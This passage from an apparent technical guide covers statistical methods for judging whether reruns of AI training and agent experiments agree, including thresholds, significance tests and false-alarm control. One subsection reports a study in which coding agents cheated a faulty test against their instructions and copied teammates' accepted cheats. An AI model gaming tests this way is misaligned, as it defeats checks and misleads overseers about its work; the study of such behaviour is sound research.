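Suppose three reruns are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 apart. Their average distance is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.016 (dividing by the number of distances, as Alimoğlu does), which add up to a threshold of 0.096. A false answer with a median distance of 0.24 fails, although it would pass with a threshold of 0.608. But a sound answer with a median distance of 0.10 also fails, perhaps only because these three reruns were unusually similar.

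The table shows how many answers each rule rejected with five reruns.

| Submitted answers | Fixed threshold | Threshold from the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Copied from another question | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| False | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False, designed to pass the fixed threshold | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| False, designed to pass the other rule | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

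The new rule needs enough reruns to estimate the spread. It rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers with three reruns, 2 with four, and none with five. Even the result with five is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 18%. The detection rate was 19 in 29, with a 95% interval of 47% to 80%. Setting *κ* to 1 doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate.

Some of the improvement came from being stricter. The best fixed threshold that accepted all 15 honest answers was 0.437, and it caught 9 of the 29 false ones. Finding it required knowing the test results in advance, so comparing 19 with 9 is fair and, if anything, favors the fixed threshold. Both of Alimoğlu's rules accepted the answer about the Civil War.

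### Why more reruns don't help an insensitive measure

With the fixed threshold, using one rerun caught 3 of the 29 false answers, and using five caught 2. Averaging over *k* independent reruns divides the random error of the measured distance by √*k* but doesn't change its expected value.

Suppose a false answer's distances to single reruns are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The distance to one rerun exceeds the threshold of 0.608 about 0.7% of the time. The average distance to five reruns has a standard deviation of 0.07, so it almost never exceeds the threshold. Adding reruns therefore makes missing the false answer more likely, and it helps only when a false answer's typical distance is already above the threshold.

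A stricter threshold helps only if the measure gives faulty answers larger distances than sound ones, and embeddings often don't. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a program meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction changed the original's meaning. The program missed all 56 edits that did so. Its alarm sounded only when similarity fell below 0.60, but replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.96. A stricter threshold may reject a faithful paraphrase before it catches a reversal, because the paraphrase may replace nearly every word while the reversal can take only one.

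When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that had the same number of words in common with the original, some embedding models did much better than the one in that program. But a rule that took word overlap into account scored 75% on one set of edited instructions and only 53% on a separately written set, where guessing would score 50%. The test sets were small, with 5 to 30 examples of each kind.

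Other ready-made comparisons can instead miss real differences. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) found that an embedding model gave contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91. Models that judge whether one sentence implies another had the reverse problem, giving only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers of very different lengths. The team trained a model to compare the specific fact a question asks for, which improved detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests.

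Anyone who plans to compare texts automatically can first try the method on faithful paraphrases and on copies with one fact reversed. If the method can't tell the paraphrases from the altered copies, more reruns won't help. It may be simpler to extract the facts that matter, such as a score or a recommendation, and compare those.

### Research conclusions

Research agents also produce conclusions, such as "the new recipe improves the model". In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested how repeatable such conclusions are by having six models analyse public appointments in a Canadian province, with 480 attempts in total. Even with identical settings, the estimated relationship between the number of appointments and the reappointment rate varied in size and direction. Most attempts found no statistically significant relationship, but a few could have led to a different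 conclusion. The differences came largely from data preparation, such as how the code sorted records and handled missing values.

A single choice of measure can account for most of the spread in results between runs. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents analysed the same stock trades. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both measures are legitimate, but they track different quantities, so averaging the two results would not give the growth rate of either.

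Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, collected nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets and had an AI auditor remove the invalid ones. About two thirds of the analyses passed, and their conclusions still differed on the direction of effects and on whether the data supported the hypothesis. The team deliberately varied the models and instructions, including telling some agents to look for supporting evidence, so reruns of an unchanged setup should vary less.

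Conclusions can also be very stable. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), 35 repeated analyses of each of two experiments agreed well on the main physical quantities. To test whether a rerun supports the original finding, a team should fix the measure, the exclusions and the statistical test beforehand. Otherwise, a reversed conclusion may only mean that the second agent answered a slightly different question.

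### When agreement predicts accuracy

Mehta's study, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether agreement among runs indicates that an answer is right. The agreement score is the share of runs that give the most common answer, so it is 0.7 if seven of ten runs answer "Paris". The table shows the results when an agent answers only if all three runs agree.

| Model | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions answered |
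|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

For three of the models, agreement between runs was a useful sign that an answer was correct, but for Gemini it was almost useless. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, so disagreement was more useful for finding doubtful answers than for correcting them.

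Part of the relationship between consistency and accuracy exists because agents tend to be both consistent and correct on easy questions. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the variety of an agent's action sequences and its accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, an agent took nearly the same path every time and usually reached a wrong answer. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors. The accuracy results come from one question-answering test with three simple tools. A follow-up on coding tasks measured how much the runs varied in length, but not whether more consistent runs succeeded more often.

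Three runs is also a small sample. An agent that gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7³) of giving it three times in a row.

### Errors that every rerun shares

Reruns can agree and still be wrong, because they usually share the same data, code and grader. If the grading program for the coding model counts some crashes as passes, every rerun will get an inflated score. Mehta found a milder case that more runs would not have fixed. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the answers that seemed consistently wrong were right but written differently from the reference, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

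Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how little repetition helps against shared errors. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. For the average of *N* answers by one model, the expected squared error is

*b*² + *A* + *B*/*N*

Here *b* is the model's overall bias, *A* is the variance of the errors that all its answers to a question share, and *B* is the variance between answers to the same question. Only the last term shrinks with more answers. If *ρ* is the shared part of the variance, *A*/(*A* + *B*), then *N* answers are worth about as much as

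*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. The typical *ρ* was 0.906, so 30 answers were worth 1.1. In practice, averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

The answers were independent in another sense, because the errors were uncorrelated once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error on each question. Thirty reruns can therefore give a good estimate of the noise floor but little evidence about whether the typical answer is right.

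Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A better check changes something the reruns share, such as by using a second grading program or a newly collected test. People can also inspect a random sample of results. If 10% of "solved" marks are wrong, a random sample of 30 problems marked as solved has a 96% chance of including at least one error.

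### Agents that see each other's work

Reruns also stop being independent when agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions prohibited. Agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

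Shared instructions can have a similar effect without contact between agents. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

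If ten agents repeat the coding experiment and nine copy a trick from the first, their ten matching scores count as one independent result. Each agent doing a rerun therefore needs a separate working copy, without access to any other agent's score, notes or solutions, including the original agent's.

Discussion between agents also makes the noise floor look too small. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents see and revise each other's estimates over three rounds, the spread within teams fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. A threshold based on the spread within such a team would flag many valid reruns by agents working alone.

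## Judging a single gap between runs

Many checks compare just two numbers, such as the original 34% and the rerun's 32%. A threshold for the gap has to allow for noise in both numbers and for uncertainty in the noise floor, which most teams estimate from only a few calibration runs.

### One original and one rerun

If the results of single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent results has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ. About 95% of values from a normal distribution fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. So if results are normally distributed and two runs differ only by noise, the gap between them will be less than 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ about 95% of the time.

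Laboratories use this calculation to check two measurements of the same material. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), an international standard, rounds the figure to 2.8 and calls the result the repeatability limit. The rule is to flag a pair of results *x*₁ and *x*₂ if

|*x*₁ − *x*₂| > 2.8 × σ

With the 1.5-point standard deviation assumed for retrainings of the coding model, the limit is 4.2 points. The gap between 34% and 32% is well below that, and about 35% of sound pairs would differ by at least as much. But the rule has little power. If the rerun's true average were three points lower than the original's, the rule would flag the gap only 29% of the time. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the limit to 3.6σ, or 5.5 points, and reduce the power further.

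The result also depends on using the right σ. With the 0.6 points assumed earlier for restarts from one late checkpoint, the limit would be 1.7 points, and the same two-point gap would exceed it. For results from different laboratories, ISO has a separate "reproducibility limit" of 2.8 times the standard deviation across laboratories. Likewise, a rerun on different hardware needs a σ that includes differences between machines.

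The rule fails if someone picked the original run for its high score. The best of five equally good runs scores on average 1.16σ above their true average, or 1.7 points here, so an ordinary rerun will usually look like a decline. Running the chosen recipe again and using the new score as the original corrects this.

A gap above the limit doesn't show which result is wrong. ISO treats both as suspect and recommends looking for the cause. It also calls for two further results, or one if they are expensive. For averages of *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, the limit becomes

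2.8 × σ × √(1/(2*n*₁) + 1/(2*n*₂))

With five runs on each side and a σ of 1.5, the threshold is 1.9 points, so a two-point gap between the averages would be just large enough to flag.

### When σ is only an estimate

ISO's rule assumes that σ is known from a large experiment. A team with a few calibration runs has only an estimate, *s*, which may be much too small, so using 2.8*s* produces false alarms more often than the intended 5% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier *t*, used earlier for Student's t intervals, corrects for this.

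If a team has *n* calibration runs, it can compare a new run with their average instead of with one noisy original. The new run has a variance of σ² and the average has a variance of σ²/*n*, so the limit for the gap is

*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Statisticians call this a prediction limit. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland (2005) derive it for normally distributed results. The table shows both kinds of limit at a 5% false alarm rate, and the effect of using 2.8*s* anyway.

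| Calibration runs | False alarm rate if a pair's limit is 2.8*s* | Correct limit for a pair of other runs | Limit for one new run against the calibration average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 6.1*s* | 5.0*s* |
| 5 | 12% | 3.9*s* | 3.0*s* |
| 10 | 8% | 3.2*s* | 2.4*s* |
| 20 | 6% | 3.0*s* | 2.1*s* |
| σ known exactly | 5% | 2.8σ | 2.0σ |

Suppose ten calibration runs of the coding model average 34%, with an *s* of 1.5 points. The limit is 3.6 points, so a rerun is normal if it scores between 30.4% and 37.6%. With three calibration runs and the same *s*, the range would be 26.5% to 41.5%, so wide that only a very large change would fall outside it.

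Averaging several reruns also narrows the range. For an average of *m* new runs, NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a guide from the US standards agency, gives

*t* × *s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

With ten calibration runs, doing three reruns instead of one lowers the limit from 3.6 points to 2.2. If only a drop matters, the one-sided limit for a single rerun is 2.9 points. But a one-sided limit would miss a suspiciously high score, such as one caused by test answers leaking into the training data.

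The calibration runs must not include the rerun under test. If that rerun had a very low score, including it would pull down the average and increase *s*, which would make the score look more normal.

### When scores don't follow a bell curve

Averages of many runs tend towards a normal distribution even if single runs don't. WPI, a US technical university, cautions in its course notes that this doesn't help with prediction limits, because a single future result keeps its original distribution however many earlier results there are. For example, if one retraining in five fails and scores ten points lower, no number of calibration runs will make the formula above correct.

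An alternative is to use only the rank of the new score. If a rerun is sound and the team made it in the same way as *n* calibration runs, it is equally likely to take any place in the order of all *n* + 1 results. The chance that it comes last is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. The conformal p-value is based on this fact:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration runs that scored as low or lower) / (*n* + 1)

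The rule flags the rerun if *p* is no higher than the chosen false alarm rate. Suppose there are 19 calibration runs and only one scored as low as the rerun. Then *p* is 2/20, or 10%, and a 5% rule does not flag the rerun. If the rerun scored lower than all 19, *p* is 1/20, or 5%, and the rule flags it. Counting tied runs as scoring "as low" can only make false alarms rarer.

As *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* describes, these p-values move in steps of 1/(*n* + 1).

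 The smallest possible value is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), and a 1% false alarm rate needs

1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.01, or *n* ≥ 99

With 98 calibration runs, even a rerun that scored zero would have a *p* of 1/99, just over 1%, so a rule with a 1% threshold could never raise an alarm. A rule that flags both the lowest and the highest score covers two ranks instead of one, so it needs 39 calibration runs for a 5% false-alarm rate and 199 for 1%.

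Few teams can retrain a model 99 times, but collecting 99 batches of tokens from a trusted server is easy. With fewer than 19 runs, even a 5% false-alarm rate requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The false alarm rate is also only an average over possible sets of calibration runs. There is a 13.5% chance (0.98⁹⁹) that 99 sound runs all miss the lowest 2% of the distribution. A team with such a set would have a true false alarm rate above 2% but couldn't tell from the 99 scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that the problem shrinks slowly as the calibration set grows. Even with 1,600 calibration points, the true rate can easily be above 1.5% when the nominal rate is 1%.

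Faulty calibration runs cause the opposite problem, making the standard method too cautious. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why. If one of the 99 runs scored 10% because of an undetected bug, a rerun would have to score 10% or less to come last. Failures that are a normal part of the procedure still belong in the calibration set.

Ranking by score also misses results that fall between two clusters, such as a rerun at 29% when failed runs score about 24% and successful ones about 34%. The team can instead rank every run, including the rerun, by its distance from the nearest other run. The rerun is about four or five points from the nearest run, while most other runs are within a point of theirs, so it usually ranks as the most isolated. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) allows such measures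 as long as they treat the calibration runs and the new run alike.

### How many runs a comparison needs

When one run on each side can't settle a question, the next step is to work out how many would. Suppose each of two groups has *n* runs. The difference between their averages has a standard deviation of σ × √(2/*n*). To detect a true gap of Δ reliably, Δ has to exceed the alarm threshold by enough that noise rarely pulls the observed gap back below it:

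Δ ≥ (z(α/2) + z(β)) × σ × √(2/*n*)

Here α is the false alarm rate and β is the chance of missing the gap. For a two-sided 5% false alarm rate, z(α/2) is 1.96, and for 80% power, z(β) is 0.84. Solving for *n* gives the number of runs per group:

*n* = 2 × (z(α/2) + z(β))² × σ² / Δ²

Verma applied this formula to the 5-point standard deviation estimated for reinforcement learning, and Bjarnason and colleagues applied it to coding agents with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. The table includes their figures and two others, 393 and 4, from the same formula.

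| True gap | Training runs per group, σ = 5 points | Agent runs per group, σ = 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 2 |
| 3 points | 44 | 4 |
| 2 points | 99 | 9 |
| 1 point | 393 | 36 |

For the two-point gap with a σ of 5, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 25 / 4 = 98.1, which rounds up to 99. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

The agent runs compare finished models, so they can't replace the training runs needed to compare recipes.

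The formula treats σ as known. If the team has to estimate σ from the same runs, the larger t multiplier raises the 9 in the table to 10 and the 2 to 3.

Reducing σ can be more efficient than adding runs, since the number of runs required depends on σ². Verma's 4-bit training runs had a smaller spread, which reduced the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. This helps only if the team cares about the 4-bit version itself. Jarmak similarly notes that lowering an agent's temperature changes the system under test.

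The formula also gives the smallest gap that a test can detect. With one run on each side and 80% power, that gap is about 4σ, or 5.9 points for the coding model. Jarmak recommends choosing Δ, the smallest difference that would change a decision, before the experiment, and giving no verdict if the budget doesn't cover enough runs to detect it.

Weak tests also exaggerate the gaps they detect. If the true gap is one point and the limit is 4.2, any measured gap that exceeds the limit is more than four times the true gap.

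### When the test's assumptions fail

To compare two groups of runs, a common choice is Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both groups are equally noisy. For groups with averages *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₂, standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, it calculates

*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Suppose five runs of the new recipe average 34.0% with a standard deviation of 1.5, and five runs of the old one average 31.5% with a standard deviation of 1.2. Then *t* is 2.5/0.86, or 2.9. The threshold for groups of this size is about 2.3, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

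*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports a false positive like Henderson and colleagues', on the same simulated robot. Two sets of five runs, all using the same algorithm and settings, differed significantly under Welch's test (p = 0.031).

A test at the 5% significance level should produce a false positive once in 20 comparisons between groups of runs from the same algorithm. To measure the actual rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and counted how often a test gave a significant difference. With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time. Welch's test did so slightly more than 5% of the time, possibly because the scores seemed to form two clusters.

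Colas and colleagues therefore prefer Welch's test and advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. This conflicts with the general preference for the bootstrap in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. For the handful of runs most teams can do, their measurements are the better guide. A team with 20 or more calibration runs can repeat the Colas experiment to measure the false alarm rate of its own test.

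A poor estimate of σ also makes the planning formula unreliable. In one example, Colas and colleagues needed 17 runs per group to reach 80% power. An estimate from five pilot runs could easily be 40% too low, and the formula would then give only seven runs per group, with a real power of about 50%. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a larger final sample than the formula prescribes.

A test can also measure the wrong kind of noise. Jarmak cites an experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of cases. The test accounted for the choice of test items but not for variation between training runs.

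### Comparing runs task by task

If two runs attempt the same tasks, their results on each task carry more information than their totals. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the original solved and *c* the number that only the rerun solved. If both runs have the same chance of solving each task, every changed task is equally likely to fall in either group. McNemar's test uses this to judge the gap:

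*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In the opening case, the original solved 170 of the 500 problems and the rerun solved 160. Suppose 60 problems were solved only by the original and 50 only by the rerun. Then *z* is 10/√110, or 0.95, which is ordinary noise. The denominator, 10.5 problems or 2.1 points, is a noise floor calculated from the list of changed tasks without any calibration runs, and it matches √2 × 1.5.

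This estimate covers only noise that affects each task independently, such as an agent's random choices. If a retrained model is slightly worse on every task, McNemar's test may correctly find a difference between the models, but it can't show whether a difference of that size is normal between training seeds.

Pairing helps most when someone wants to know which model is better on tasks in general. Suppose one model scores 34% and another 31%. If each attempts its own random set of 500 tasks, the gap has a standard error of about 3.0 points, partly because one set may be easier than the other. The table shows what happens if both attempt the same 500 tasks.

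| Solved only by the better model | Solved only by the other | Standard error of the gap | *z* | Tasks per model for the same precision without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 50 | 2.1 points | 1.4 | about 950 |
| 25 | 10 | 1.2 points | 2.5 | about 3,200 |

The same three-point gap is noise in the first row but significant in the second, where the models' results are more consistent. Pairing saves about 900 total attempts in the first row and 5,300 in the second.

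For graded scores, a paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task and analyses the differences. If both models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of *r* across tasks, pairing multiplies the required number of tasks by 1 − *r*. At a correlation of 0.7, 300 shared tasks give the same precision as 1,000 separate tasks for each model.

Pairing training runs by seed probably saves much less. Summers and Dinneen found that slightly changing a single weight produced nearly the full spread between runs, so runs of two recipes that start from the same seed may soon have little in common.

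The tasks must also be identical. Jarmak found that in one planned comparison, the two systems received tasks with the same names, but the code repository had been changed for only one of them, so the pairing was invalid.

### Results that aren't independent

These formulas count every task as a separate piece of evidence. Tasks that share a codebase may instead rise and fall together, as may several attempts at the same task. If tasks come in groups of *m* and the differences within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of

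√(1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Suppose the 500 problems come from 50 codebases with ten problems each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The factor is √1.9, or 1.38. In the second row of the table above, *z* would fall from 2.5 to 1.8, and the gap would no longer be significant.

A simple way to allow for this is to average the differences within each codebase and treat the 50 averages as the data. This works well when there are many groups of similar size. With only a few groups, the standard error is very uncertain.

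In a single run by Jarmak, one agent configuration beat another by 0.054 on five tasks, mostly because of a 0.300 advantage on one of them. Jarmak then ran each configuration three more times and averaged the repeats for each task, which left five paired differences instead of 15. The average gap fell to 0.0035, and the 0.300 advantage disappeared. The t value was 2.41, below the significance threshold of 2.78 for five differences. Treating the 15 results as independent would have lowered the threshold to 2.14 without adding any tasks.

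### Showing that two results match

A rerun that passes all these checks may still differ from the original, because noise could have hidden the difference. In another of Colas and colleagues' experiments, the difference between two versions of an algorithm was not significant under Welch's test with five runs each (p = 0.1), but it was significant with ten runs each.

In the opening case, the 2.8σ rule accepts the rerun's 32% as consistent with both the new recipe's 34% and the old recipe's 31%.

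An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin *M*, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. It then concludes that two results are equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction:

|observed gap| + 1.645 × standard error < *M*

This is the same as requiring the 90% interval for the gap to lie entirely between −*M* and *M*. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. If σ is an estimate, a t multiplier replaces 1.645.

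The table shows the results of both kinds of test for the coding model, with a σ of 1.5 and a margin of two points. A difference is significant if its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Average gap | Runs per group | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 1 | −6.2 to 2.2 | −5.5 to 1.5 | Undecided |
| −0.3 | 10 | −1.6 to 1.0 | −1.4 to 0.8 | Equivalent |
| −3.0 | 10 | −4.3 to −1.7 | −4.1 to −1.9 | Different |
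| −0.8 | 40 | −1.5 to −0.1 | −1.4 to −0.2 | Different, but by too little to matter |

The first row shows the opening case. Even if the rerun had scored exactly 34%, the 90% interval would have been plus or minus 3.5 points, so one matching pair can't show equivalence within two points.

If two procedures are truly equal, the number of runs per group needed for an 80% chance of showing it is

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × σ² / *M*²

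If σ is 1.5, this gives 10 runs for a two-point margin and 39 for a one-point margin, slightly more than are needed to detect gaps of those sizes. Pairing by task can reduce these numbers when the question is about tasks in general.

The team has to base the margin on the decision it faces, and should set it before seeing the rerun. With a margin of more than three points, the new recipe could count as "equivalent" to the old one even if its three-point gain were real. If only a drop would matter, the team needs to check just the lower end of the interval. These error rates apply to one planned comparison, so repeating the test on many reruns requires stricter thresholds.

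## Controlling false alarms across many reruns

Agents running a research program may repeat hundreds of experiments a day, check each on many measures and look at the results before the runs finish. Each extra check or look is another chance for noise to trigger a false alarm. When real problems are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber true ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 reruns have a real problem, and a check has a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. It catches 8 of the 10 problems, but it also flags about 50 of the 990 sound reruns, so only about one alarm in seven is real. If a share *π* of reruns has a problem and *α* is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

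*π* × power / (*π* × power + (1 − *π*) × *α*)

A stricter threshold raises this share but misses more problems. The table compares three thresholds on the same 1,000 reruns, assuming all ten problems are the same size. The last column shows the factor by which the number of runs per comparison would have to increase to restore 80% power.

| False alarm rate | Problems caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Runs needed for 80% power |
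|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 of 10 | 50 | 14% | 1 |
| 1% | 6 of 10 | 10 | 37% | 1.5 times as many |
| 0.1% | 3 of 10 | 1 | 76% | 2.2 times as many |

Most alarms from the strictest rule would be real, but it would miss seven of the ten problems. With 2.2 times as many runs, it would catch eight and still raise only one false alarm.

Benson, Schmit and Schreiber (2013), in *Silent error detection in numerical time-stepping schemes*, expected the same imbalance when checking scientific simulations for hardware errors. They accepted it because redoing a few steps takes little time. A halt that waits for a person takes much longer, so it needs a much lower false alarm rate.

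Until a team has reviewed enough reruns, it can only guess what share of them are faulty. If only one rerun in 1,000 is faulty, even the 0.1% rule raises about three false alarms for every real one.

### Starting from the reviewers' time

A team can also base the false alarm rate on how many false alarms its reviewers have time to check. If they can check *B* a day and the team does *N* reruns a day, the rate can be at most *B*/*N*. With 200 reruns and time for two false alarms a day, the limit is 1%.

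For one original and one rerun with a σ of 1.5 points, a 1% false-alarm rate requires the 5.5-point threshold from the previous section. At that threshold, a real gap has to be about 7.2 points for the check to catch it 80% of the time. It would catch a three-point drop only 12% of the time.

Averaging four runs on each side halves the threshold to 2.7 points and the detectable gap to 3.6. If the team still does only 200 reruns a day, it can check 50 results instead of 200. Accepting two false alarms in 50 checks allows a false alarm rate of 4%, which lowers the threshold to 2.2 points and the detectable gap to 3.1. Checking a quarter of the results well makes more sense than checking all of them poorly when a few results support most of the later work.

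The budget is only an average. If false alarms average two a day and occur independently, about one day in 20 will have five or more. True alarms also take up reviewers' time, so a team that can review four alarms a day should plan for fewer than four false ones.

### Many measures on one rerun

A rerun of a training experiment may produce 20 numbers to compare, such as scores on several tests, the refusal rate and the average answer length. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, a rerun with no real divergence has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm.

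The Bonferroni correction divides the overall false alarm rate by the number of checks. For an overall rate of 5% and 20 checks, it flags a measure only if its p-value is at most 0.25%. This limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false flag among all the checks, to 5% however the measures are related.

Holm's method gives the same protection and can flag more results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *j*th one with *α*/(*m* − *j* + 1), and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether an agent has become worse, uses Holm's method when one test suite covers many scenarios.

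The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. For a chosen rate *q*, it finds the largest *j* for which the *j*th smallest p-value is at most *j* × *q*/*m*. It then flags the measures with the *j* smallest p-values.

The table shows all three methods applied to the five smallest p-values from 20 checks, with *α* and *q* both at 5%. The other 15 are above 5%.

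| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.0085 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0210 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni flags two measures, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

Bonferroni or Holm is better for deciding whether to halt work, because a single false flag can stop it. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of reruns for people to inspect. If it flags 40 reruns at a *q* of 5%, about two of them should be false alarms, which wastes little of the reviewers' time. When nothing is wrong, it also limits the chance of any flag to 5%, provided the checks are independent or tend to move together. But its threshold for flagging a rerun loosens as it finds more real problems, so problems in some experiments raise the risk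 of halting sound ones.

Bonferroni reduces power. A check that catches a given difference 80% of the time at 5% catches it only 41% of the time at 0.25%. The team can divide the 5% unevenly to keep more power for the measure it cares about most. With 4% for the main score and 1% shared among the other 19 measures, power for the main score is 77%.

When measures are closely related, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. A team with enough calibration runs can avoid this by combining the measures into a single score. It estimates each measure's average and standard deviation from one set of runs. For each run in a second set, it then records the largest distance of any measure from its average, in standard deviations. A rerun is suspicious if its own largest distance exceeds nearly all of the recorded ones. With the rank-based p-value described earlier, 19 runs in the second set are enough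 for a 5% false alarm rate, regardless of the number of measures.

### Looking at results as they arrive

People often check an experiment several times while it runs. If someone tests the accumulated results at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. That is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each check includes the data from earlier ones. With enough checks, even a sound experiment will eventually trigger a false alarm.

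Companies often use a language model as a "judge" to grade another model's answers, and they watch for changes in the judge by comparing its grades with human ones. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a standard significance test at the 5% level after every new comparison. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant answers and 67% of the streams of summaries.

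Sequential tests are designed to account for repeated looks at the data. Three of them, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), CUSUM and e-processes, can use the same evidence but accumulate it differently.

Suppose the coding model's sound reruns average 34% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the team wants to detect a drop of one standard deviation. If a rerun scores *d* standard deviations below 34%, its evidence for a drop is

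*x* = *d* − 0.5

This is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the score is after such a drop than without one. A score of 31% has a *d* of 2 and an *x* of 1.5, so it is about 4.5 (e^1.5) times more likely after a drop. A score of 34.6% has an *x* of −0.9, which is evidence against a drop.

The SPRT adds up *x* until the total reaches one of two boundaries. For a false alarm rate *α* and a chance *β* of missing the drop, it stops with the verdict

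- "dropped" if the total is at least ln((1 − *β*)/*α*)
- "sound" if the total is at most ln(*β*/(1 − *α*))

With an *α* of 5% and a *β* of 10%, the boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", never gives the verdict "sound". It resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *dₜ* − *k*)

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Here the slack *k* is 0.5, which makes each step equal to *x*, and *h* is 4. Without the reset, a long fault-free period would build up a large negative total, which a later fault would first have to cancel out. The slack makes the total tend downward while nothing is wrong. Without the slack, the total can wander across the threshold by chance, as *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains for radio signals.

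An e-process works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each result. While the claim is true, the factor must average at most 1, so the bets make no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, however often someone checks. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. In this example the factor is e^*x*.

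The table follows ten invented reruns. A bug lowers the true average by about two points from the fifth onwards.

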